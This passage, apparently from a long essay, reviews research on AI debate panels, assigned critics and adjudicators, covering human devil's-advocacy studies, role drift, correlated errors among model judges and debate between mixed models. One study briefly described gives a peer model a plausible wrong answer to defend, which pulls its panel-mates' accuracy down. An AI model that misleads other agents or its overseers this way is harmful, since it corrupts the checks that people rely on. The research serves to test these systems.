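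The adjudicator is a separate agent that reads each challenge together with the rebuttal. It doesn't see the instructions that give the debaters their outlooks, makes no arguments and holds no position of its own. It scores both sides from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, using standards that the user chooses. The user also sets two weights, w_L and w_E, which add up to 1:

score = w_L × logic + w_E × ethics

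If the challenger outscores the defender by at least a set threshold, the adjudicator rules the critique valid. If the defender leads by that much, the adjudicator rules the rebuttal valid. Otherwise, it calls the exchange unresolved. The defender must weaken its position after a valid critique and add an uncertainty to its list after an unresolved exchange. A valid rebuttal strengthens the defender's position.

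The weights can decide the verdict. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.6 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.1.

| Weights for logic and ethics | Challenger | Defender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Critique valid |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Unresolved |
| 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Rebuttal valid |

Giovannelli and Kent saw a similar reversal when an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated free will. They ran ten five-round debates for each way of scoring, always from the same starting positions. The Empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic or a balance of logic and ethics. The Supernaturalist did better, with similar arguments, when the adjudicator scored only ethics, using a duty-based standard. Hiding the debaters' outlooks from an adjudicator therefore doesn't make it neutral, and readers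 need the scores and weights as well as the verdict to see why one side won.

In another experiment, adding a third debater made each debater's final positions more alike across repeated debates. Giovannelli and Kent regard this as refinement, but more consistent positions aren't necessarily better. Their main measure of success has a similar weakness, because a debater can raise its score by adding claims that are no stronger than the ones it has. The score is the average strength of a debater's n remaining claims multiplied by n / (n + 1). With an average strength of 0.8, two claims give a score of 0.53 and nine give 0.72.

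The debaters and the adjudicator also ran on the same model, o4-mini, so the adjudicator may overlook the same faults as the debaters. For the payment app, the adjudicator would need access to the evidence as well as the challenge and the rebuttal. If the defender claims that engineers reversed the database change in four minutes, the adjudicator has to be able to check the claim in the log.

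## Models and people told to object

An opponent who argues an assigned side can help a judge by finding evidence. How the opponent affects the other participants is a separate question, which researchers studied in human groups decades before anyone assigned the role to a language model.

Much of that research concerns two ways to organize opposition. In devil's advocacy, some members of a group propose a plan and others criticize it, without having to offer their own. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also develop a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both plans before deciding. For the payment app, a devil's advocate would criticize the plan to release tonight. In a dialectical inquiry, the critics would also work out a plan to wait a week.

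### Assigned opposition in human groups

In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with consensus, where members discuss until everyone can accept a decision. Both forms of opposition led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

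Open conflict may help a group make better use of its members' abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either form of assigned opposition did significantly better than this average, but consensus groups did not. Beating the average is a modest achievement, since a group could do it by adopting its best member's plan.

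Other experiments used the expert approach as their baseline, in which managers base their decision on a staff expert's analysis and proposal. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the early results as conflicting. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory experiments favored devil's advocacy over the expert approach. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that past research found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry better than the expert approach. Which of the two works better may depend on the task. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also most satisfied with dialectical inquiry, contrary to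 the earlier experiments.

So assigned opposition can be better than none. To find out whether sincere opposition is better still, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues ran experiments comparing the two. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of them. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that the experimenters had written in advance and presented as other people's. Two of these people shared her view that the compensation should be low. In one condition, a third person, B, agreed too. In the others, B argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, the participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated her own ideas from paraphrases of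 what she had read.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up the view they already held rather than think in new directions. Their own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates whose real opinion was known to match the assigned side, known to contradict it, or unknown. The wording was identical, so any difference between the two kinds of dissent had to come from what participants knew about the dissenter. People who heard the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who heard any of the three devil's advocates.

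Surprisingly, a devil's advocate who really held the assigned opinion, and so presumably meant the arguments, still had less effect than someone who dissented without being told to. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. People have little reason to look for a good answer if it won't change the objector's mind.

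Outside a scripted exchange, sincere dissenters may also differ from assigned ones in what they know and how they weigh it. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied this tendency in three-person groups formed from 201 employees and managers. In some groups, the members had all individually favored the same option, and in others they had not. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real differences of opinion reduced the tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

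Genuine disagreement and assigned dissent can work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment on whether three-person groups would keep backing a losing option as they repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups backed it less when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

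Real disagreement probably matters most when each member holds different evidence. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, studied tasks where members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know, and found that dissent improved the decisions. Three copies of a model given the same documents have no separate evidence to pool, even if their prompts assign them different roles.

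### Five measurements of one debate

Nemeth's experiments measured how an objection affected the people who heard it. Qian's forced-objection experiment did the same for models. Its main part used 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as which of four dangers is the greatest threat to the world. The panels had two or three members. Some consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some of Terra and two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

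After a blind round, the members took turns replying to one another. Before each turn, a program assigned the member a friendly, hostile or neutral prompt. The friendly prompt told the member to look for common ground and concede points readily. The hostile prompt told it to stress-test every position, including its own, and not to agree "merely to be agreeable". The neutral prompt set no tone. With each reply, the member also reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now chose, and stated its position in a paragraph. The other members saw only the reply.

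Qian measured five things in these debates:

- reported agreement, on a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree"
- agreement in the reply text, as judged by a model that saw neither the member's label nor the tone
- change of position from one turn to the next
- the probabilities the model gave to each answer, and to endorsing its earlier position
- the difference between a member's initial and final positions

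The tone greatly affected reported agreement. In the table, which covers two-member panels, the first three columns give the percentage of replies that reported strong agreement, and the last gives the percentage that reported qualified disagreement under hostile instructions.

| Panel | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Hostile, qualified disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
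| Models from one family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| Models from different developers | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 43.7 |

Across panels of both sizes, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The program assigned tones without regard to what the members had said, so the instruction caused the gap. The agreement labels therefore reflected the prompt more than the question. Outright rejection was rare even under hostile instructions. Only nine of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement, and copies of Terra mostly moved to qualified agreement instead.

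The members' labels mostly matched what they wrote. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a reply the same label as the member who wrote it in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases. Most often, when they differed, the judgeklassified qualified agreement as strong agreement, which it did for 19% to 28% of the replies labeled as qualified. In one of Qian's checks, a person agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 replies. An auditor therefore can't avoid the effect of tone by reading the transcript instead of the labels.

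Members' answers changed much less. In two-member panels, members switched to another option in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. The switches were concentrated in turns where a peer had pushed back and the member then reported strong agreement with the objection. In those turns, members switched in all 16 cases among copies of one model, all 19 within one model family, and 11 of 20 in mixed panels. The 100% rates are less significant than they seem, because a member that fully endorses an objection to its answer has almost conceded by definition.

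In the other nine cases in the mixed panels, a member said it strongly agreed with an opposing message and then kept its answer. An auditor could read this as staged agreement, but the peer may have objected to the member's reasoning rather than its answer. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl, but Terra challenged Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental human right. Inkling conceded the point, rewrote its position and rightly kept its answer.

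### What an argument does to the probabilities

An option can become less likely without losing its place as the most likely one. Qian therefore read the probabilities of the two models for which they were available, Qwen and Inkling. Before a turn, the model saw the debate so far and had to name its preferred option with a single letter. If c is the option it chose at its previous turn t′, then

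change in support = p_t(c) − p_t′(c)

On average, Qwen's support for its previous choice rose from 92.1% to 95.5%, and Inkling's rose from 96.3% to 96.9%. After a peer's objection, Qwen's support still rose by 3.0 points, but Inkling's fell by 1.3 points.

These figures leave out each member's first turn, when it read the question together with its own blind answer. Compared with reading the question alone, this raised the probability Qwen gave its blind answer from 45.9% to 93.0%, and Inkling's from 77.7% to 98.7%. Seeing their own answers changed the probabilities far more than any peer's argument did later. A company that wants a member to remain open to objections might try leaving the member's earlier answer out of its prompt, though Qian didn't test this.

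A second reading isolates the argument itself. The model saw its earlier position paragraph and rated its agreement with it from 1 to 7. In one version of the prompt, the latest message was the peer's actual reply. In the other, it was a sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated until it was about as long. Everything else was the same. The effect of the argument is

change in endorsement = Σ k × p_argument(k) − Σ k × p_filler(k)

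where k runs over the seven ratings. When both members were in qualified disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 with the filler and 5.81 with the argument. After objections, its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. After a peer had strongly agreed with it, this happened in one of 87. Inkling's ratings barely moved.

What its peers wrote changed how fully Qwen endorsed its reasons, but not which answer it chose. Forced objections lowered its endorsement rating by 1.23 points on average, about as much as unforced pushback did in the main debates (0.92 to 1.18 points). Nemeth's participants reacted differently to sincere and assigned dissent because they knew which was which. Qian's instruction to object was private, so Qwen couldn't discount the objection as assigned. If the same held for people, hiding a devil's advocate's assignment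 would restore the effect of the dissent, but it would also deceive the group.

Qian compared each member's first and last positions and found the same option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Three-member panels had longer debates and exposed each member to two peers, but their members didn't change position more often.

### Why a steady position can be reasonable

The survey questions have no right answers, so keeping an option isn't an error and switching doesn't show open-mindedness. Many exchanges also gave the members little reason to switch. Some pairs chose the same option from the start. No member had tools or web access, and all worked from the same question, so a peer could offer a new perspective but no new facts. A person who has thought about a political question would also rarely change their view after four turns of such an exchange.

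The rare switches fit this account. In one, Terra was answering a survey question on whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. It first chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that a sexual orientation isn't something to approve or condemn. Inkling replied that people ordinarily read the question as one about gay people's lives and relationships, so this choice could look evasive. Terra agreed and switched to "morally acceptable". Its new reasons included a consideration missing from its first answer, but only a rerun without Inkling's message could show that the message caused the change.

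Qian concludes that designers should give members different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences between models, but leaves testing this to later work. The advice matches the research on hidden profiles. It also limits how far the five measurements apply to the payment app. If only one member has read the log of the reversed database change, the others should change their positions when it shows them the log. A panel that kept 95% of its answers in that situation would be ignoring evidence.

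### Roles that give way to facts

Qian varied the instruction on questions that facts do little to settle. When facts do more to settle a question, a model can fail to take its assigned role at all. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, studied TRUST, a system that assesses political statements. Three AI advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, each receive a statement with a fact-check report, and a set of fixed rules combines their scores. Dietrich gave them 30 statements in English, five times each, and had another model, Mistral Large, classify every assessment as critical, balanced or charitable without being told which advocate had written it.

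The critical advocate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a critical assessment in 80% of runs, and the balanced advocate, GPT-5.2, a balanced one in 89%. The charitable advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a charitable assessment in only 10%. Of its 150 texts, 69 were critical, 66 balanced and 15 charitable. Dietrich scores such drift by placing the roles at −1, 0 and +1 and averaging the distance between the assigned role and the one the text expresses. For the charitable advocate,

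(69 × 2 + 66 × 1 + 15 × 0) / 150 = 1.36

out of a possible 2. The system's rules then combine three scores as if they came from three perspectives, when in nearly half of the runs the supposed defender had joined the attack.

The prompt itself caused at least some of this, because it told all the advocates that the fact-check always takes precedence. A revised prompt asked the charitable advocate to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even in statements that the fact-check contradicted. Claude then stayed in its role in 39% of runs. Dietrich sorted these runs by the score from −2 to +2 that the advocate gave to the statement's factual quality, and did the same in a separate test of the critical advocate:

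| Score for factual quality | Claude stayed charitable | Gemini stayed critical |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | 100% |
| −1 | 0% | 78% |
| 0 | 51% | 0% (two runs) |
| +1 | 100% | 0% |
| +2 | – | 0% |

Dietrich concludes that a model's assessment of the facts overrides its assigned role, and that prompts can't prevent this. The table makes the effect look sharper than it is, because the advocate gave the score in the same run as it wrote the assessment. An advocate that had started criticizing for any reason would probably also give a low score. An independent rating of each statement would avoid this problem.

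The claim about prompts is also too strong. Dietrich compared only two prompts, and Mistral Large followed the second better than Claude did. As the charitable advocate, Mistral stayed in its role in 67% of runs, and in 31% of those where it scored the facts at −1. Its failures were also less severe. Dietrich's figures imply that Claude switched fully to criticism in 57 of its 92 failures, while Mistral did so in 15 of 48 and became balanced in the rest. But Mistral was also the classifier, so it was judging its own texts and may have been more likely to label them charitable because they matched its own interpretation of charity.

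Whether an advocate should keep arguing its assigned side depends on what the company wants from it. If the aim is to hear the best case for each side, an advocate that changes sides has failed, and the system should at least report the switch. If readers treat the critic's objection as a warning, a critic that doesn't attack a well-supported statement is more useful than one that attacks everything. For example, Gemini received the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which Dietrich says mainstream economics supports. In two of five runs, the critical advocate defended the statement.

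### An adversary who left the constitution unchanged

An assigned objector can also stay in its role and still make no difference. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played a neutral Secretary and five debaters with different outlooks, including a Libertarian and a Communitarian. In half the sessions, it also played the "Hegemon", an authoritarian adversary. There is no such comparison, with and without the objector, for the challenger in MAI-DxO.

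The debaters wrote proposals in a blind round, reacted to the pooled proposals and gave their final arguments. The Secretary then drafted a constitution from the reactions and arguments, and the debaters voted on each clause. The Hegemon cast 25.4% of its votes against, a larger share than any other debater. When Z-AI's model GLM-4.5-Air played the Hegemon, it cast about 94% of its votes against, which would look like fierce opposition to a reader of the transcripts.

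The constitutions from sessions with the Hegemon were statistically indistinguishable from the others in how their clauses were spread over 11 themes. They were also neither closer to human law nor further from it. Ricaud and Galushko point out that a single dissenter can't defeat a clause under majority rule. The votes also couldn't have changed the text they analyzed, because the Secretary wrote it before the voting. The Hegemon could have influenced that text only through its proposals, reactions and arguments.

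The Hegemon's objections may have had an effect that the comparison of themes was too coarse to detect. For example, a clause about shutting down an agent counts under the same theme whether it forbids shutdown or sets out who may order it. Ricaud and Galushko also matched clauses to the debaters' opening proposals by similarity of wording. Of the clauses with an identifiable source, 7% came from the Hegemon and around 15% from each of most other debaters. But the Hegemon attended only half of the sessions, so its share when present was probably close to theirs.

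In two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the adversarial role, the Hegemon, voted for every clause. Its first proposals, written in the blind round before it had seen anyone else's, were already as cooperative as the others, so peer pressure can't explain its votes. An auditor with only the final votes couldn't have told whether the model had never adopted the role or had abandoned it under pressure. A better role prompt might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

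The Global Digital Rights Expert had the most influence of any debater, contributing 36% of the traceable clauses. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the program, which ran the debaters in alphabetical order by file name, so the expert always went first. The expert could also consult a set of documents that the other four regular debaters lacked, which may explain part of its lead. Either way, a detail of the setup seems to have shaped the constitutions more than an adversary did. Yao and colleagues' agreeable and resistant personas likewise had only a small effect on accuracy.

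### Changing the instruction, then the evidence

Nemeth's experiment kept the arguments the same and varied only the dissenter's sincerity. Nobody can set a model's sincerity this way, but a company can separately vary the instruction and the evidence it gives the model to find out which one an objection depends on.

For the payment app, the company would run its critic on the same release under four conditions. The critic receives either a neutral instruction to assess the release or an instruction to oppose it. The documents either include the log showing that engineers reversed the database change, or they don't. Suppose that over many runs, the critic objects to the release this often:

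| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 80% | 15% |
| Instruction to oppose | 100% | 95% |

Two differences matter:

- instruction effect = objection rate when told to oppose − objection rate under the neutral instruction, with the same documents
- evidence effect = objection rate without the log − objection rate with it, under the same instruction

The instruction to oppose raises the objection rate by 80 points when the documents include the log. Including the log lowers the rate by 65 points under the neutral instruction, but by only 5 points when the critic must oppose. The company can treat the neutral critic's objections as information about the release. The other critic's objections mostly reflect its prompt, although both may sound equally worried in a transcript.

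A test needs to vary both the instruction and the evidence. A company that varied only the instruction would see that a critic follows it, but not whether the critic also takes the documents into account. If it varied only the evidence, it might find a critic unresponsive without learning that one line in the prompt was the cause. Qian's tones vary the instruction, and the comparison between a peer's argument and the filler sentence varies the evidence. Dietrich's study contains rough versions of both. Claude's charitable assessments rose from 10% to 39% when the prompt was revised, though the two figures come from separate sets of runs. Keeping the prompt the same, Dietrich also replaced the German fact-checks from Gemini with ones from Perplexity, which found about twice as many contradictions, and Claude's charitable assessments fell from 48% to 33%. The same replacement had no significant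 effect on English statements or on Mistral.

The test can mislead if the log changes the critic's answer only by making the prompt longer or more official. Qian's filler controls for length. A stricter version would use a log of the same length and format that records a failed reversal. A critic that objects less strongly after reading that log is responding to the presence of a log rather than its content.

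The number of runs matters too. When objection rates are near 50%, chance can produce a gap of 30 percentage points between two conditions with 20 runs each, but rarely produces more than 10 with 200 runs each. That many runs is practical for a critic that reads a few pages, but not for a panel that debates for an hour, so a company would have to test such a panel on a sample of past decisions.

An objection rate is also too crude a measure for a critic whose job is to find fault. If a model must always object, evidence can change what it objects to but not how often it objects. Without the log, such a critic may say that nobody can reverse the database change. With the log, it may drop this point and observe that the engineers tested the reversal on a database a hundredth of the real size. The critic raises the second objection only because it read the log, and the engineers can check whether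 that objection is true.

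## Panels of different models and the errors they share

A company that wants independent objections could build its panel from several developers' models instead of copies of a single model. Models with different training might miss different problems, so one could notice a database change that another overlooks. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### The value of independent errors

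In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet studied how often a majority vote is right. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. Then

Pr(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k above n / 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine voters, this rises to 90.1%.

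Voting improves accuracy much less if most of the voters get the same questions wrong. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall. On the hard questions, the majority vote of nine voters is right only 10% of the time, because each voter is usually wrong.

| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared hard questions |
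|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 69.9% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | about 66.7% |

With shared hard questions, nine voters do no better than one, and a very large panel does worse.

### Nine judges worth 2.18 votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a real panel falls short of Condorcet's ideal. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is playing guitar on a stage" neither implies nor contradicts "The man is a professional musician". The reference answer was the most common one among 100 people. The panel took a majority vote after a blind round.

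For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the two err together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this average into a number of effective votes. Record each judge's answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of that record, assumed equal for all n judges. The share of judges who are wrong is the average of the n records. Its variance includes n terms of size v, one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of size r × v, one for each ordered pair, where r is the average correlation:

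variance of the share = (n × v + n × (n − 1) × r × v) / n² = v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With m independent judges, the variance would be v / m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same average correlation, five judges would give 1.95, and no number of judges could give more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

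The number describes how much the votes vary together, but it isn't enough to predict how often the majority is right. In the earlier example with hard questions, the correlation is 0.38, so nine voters count as about 2.2, and the majority is right 70% of the time. Another panel could have the same correlation if all nine voters gave the same answer on 38% of the questions and answered independently on the rest. Its majority would be right 82% of the time.

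Kohli therefore calculated how accurate the vote would have been if the nine judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently. The predicted accuracy was 94%, but the actual accuracy was 72.0%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Even a rule that let any single judge block a decision would have failed on those 51, because no judge gave the right answer.

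The judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on about 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that unanimous judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time if their errors were independent. Every judge was also wrong on about 22 other questions, but there the panel split between the two wrong answers, so a reader would have seen a disagreement in which neither side was right.

Kohli found similar results on two more sets of language questions and on a task where the judges chose the better of two AI responses:

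| Task | Effective votes | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better hypothesis | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a company would need questions with known answers to identify that judge. An average judge was right 67.5% of the time on the main set, so the vote is a reasonable choice for a company that can't tell which judge is best. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

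The judges may share some errors because they read the instructions the same way. When all nine judges were wrong, about half the mistakes were "contradiction" answers that the people had not given, and the models may simply use that word more broadly than the people did. Many of the sentence pairs are also ambiguous, but ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options barely changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes.

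Panels of ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same formula. This comparison favors people, since the reference answer is the majority human answer.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using judges from different developers reduced the correlation only slightly in Kohli's panel. Two judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Removing Gemini from the full panel made the vote 1.3 points more accurate.

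A larger panel at Amazon benefited more from mixing. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built 21 judges by combining seven model families with three prompts each. The judges checked whether a product description supports a claim about the product. If a laptop stand's description mentions a "Silver Finish", for example, the claim that it is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and its weight is unknown.

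The errors of judges from the same family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. The average over all pairs was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. Three models with one prompt each are better than one model with three prompts, at the same number of calls. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.8 votes and the single model to 1.5, and their average accuracy was 91.8% and 89.9% respectively.

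The full panel scored 95.2%, about three points above its best single judge. But Scarinci and colleagues had experts decide the right answer only when the panel's majority disagreed with the data generator's label, and accepted the shared answer as correct for the other 88.9% of products. An expert who checked 400 of these shared answers overturned 12. The panel therefore got credit for some wrong answers, and a single judge may have been marked wrong for correctly disagreeing. If the best judge was right in most of the cases where the shared answer was wrong, the panel's lead could disappear.

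The evidence for shared errors goes well beyond these two panels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

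Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for these similarities. Replacing every panel member with the strongest model from each developer may therefore make the members more accurate but less independent.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate these figures. If the key marks a wrong option as correct, models that give the true answer appear to share an error. The same caution applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models got wrong. Sometimes all 37 gave the same wrong answer.

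Shared errors also make an adjudicator less reliable. Kim and colleagues had each developer's strongest model grade other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each grader overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer.

### When different models debate

A debate could still help a mixed panel if its members recognize one another's right answers. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), show mathematically that a debate among models with similar abilities or similar answers can converge on the majority opinion. If the majority shares a mistake, the debate then spreads it to the other members. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Estornell and Liu also conclude that a mix of abilities should improve the debate.

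*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tests that conclusion with three models of very different strength, which are, from strongest to weakest, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Panels of three answered 100 questions from each of three question sets, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table gives the majority vote's percentage accuracy before and after two rounds of debate.

| Panel | Commonsense | MMLU | School math |
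|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
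| GPT alone | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |

Debate lowered the score in 15 of the 21 comparisons, although many of the changes were within the margin of error. Only one panel scored higher than GPT alone, with 94.6% versus 93.2% on school math. Adding weaker models to GPT therefore required extra calls and brought almost no benefit.

However, debate seems to have hurt mixed panels and panels of a single model about equally, so the results don't show that mixing models caused the losses. Panels of three copies of one model lost accuracy in six of nine comparisons, and their average loss over all nine was 2.5 points. The average loss for mixed panels was 2.0 points.

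The researchers also told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, to discourage them from agreeing for the sake of agreement. This did not clearly reduce how often models switched from right answers to wrong ones. Models were most likely to give up a right answer when no other member shared it, as happens when only one member has noticed a fault.

### Gains borrowed from a stronger member

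Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, offer an explanation for when a different model helps. They set up panels with two copies of one model, the receivers, and one different model, the peer. As a control, three copies of the receiver debated one another. The gain is how much more the receivers improve in the mixed panel than in the control. Two quantities predict it:

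- gap = the peer's accuracy − the receiver's accuracy, on the same questions
- reception = the share of cases where a receiver was wrong and the peer right in which the receiver then changed to a right answer

If the peer knows everything the receiver knows and more, the gap is the share of questions where the receiver has something to learn. The receiver then learns it at the rate given by reception, so

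gain ≈ gap × reception, if the gap is positive

Nilayam and colleagues tested this with nine combinations of receiver, peer and math questions. With six stronger peers, the average gain after one round was 9.6 points. With three weaker peers, it was 0.5 points. They then kept Qwen-7B as the receiver, with an accuracy of 58.7% on hard math problems, and compared two further peers:

| Peer | Gap | Reception | Gain after one round |
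|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1 points | 62% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 points | 60% | 16.9 points |

Qwen adopted correct answers from both peers at about the same rate, and gained more from the peer that had more of them. Multiplying the adoption rate by each peer's accuracy lead over Qwen gives 5.7 and 13.0 points, less than the actual gains. One reason is that the lead subtracts the problems only Qwen solved from those only the peer solved, so it undercounts the problems where the peer could help.

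Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is partly true by definition, because reception and gain both count wrong answers that become right. More useful evidence comes from a rule fitted to the first nine combinations, which used Qwen's measured reception of Gemma to predict a gain of 15.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

A weaker model can persuade its peers without helping them much. In a test of questions requiring several facts, Qwen-7B joined two copies of Gemma, which were 10.8 points more accurate. The Gemma copies adopted Qwen's right answers 62.5% of the time, but they also gave up more of their own right answers, and the net gain was only 1.2 points.

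These results cast doubt on the idea that different models can reason together to answers none of them could find alone. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could make the comparison, the panel's best majority score never exceeded the peer's best score in the same debate. Across the nine combinations with a stronger peer, including the later tests, debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to the peer. Even the panel's best round, picked in hindsight, beat the peer's first answer in only three of the nine.

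The account doesn't fit every panel in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. GPT was 49 points more accurate than Mistral on MMLU, yet the accuracy of a panel of one GPT and two Mistrals fell from 65.8% to 58.8%. Nilayam and colleagues measured reception rates between 15% and 83%, so the Mistrals may have taken up few of GPT's answers. The studies also use different measures of accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues track the receivers' own accuracy, while the 7-point drop is in the majority vote, which can also fall if the two Mistrals persuade GPT or settle on the same wrong answer.

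A member that can raise the others' accuracy can also lower it. Nilayam and colleagues gave the peer a plausible wrong answer to defend. After four rounds, Qwen was 21.4 points more accurate than the control when paired with an honest GPT-OSS-120B, and 6.2 points less accurate when paired with the adversarial one. If the strongest member of the company's panel receives a false document, the weaker members offer little protection.

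### Seven values and seven models

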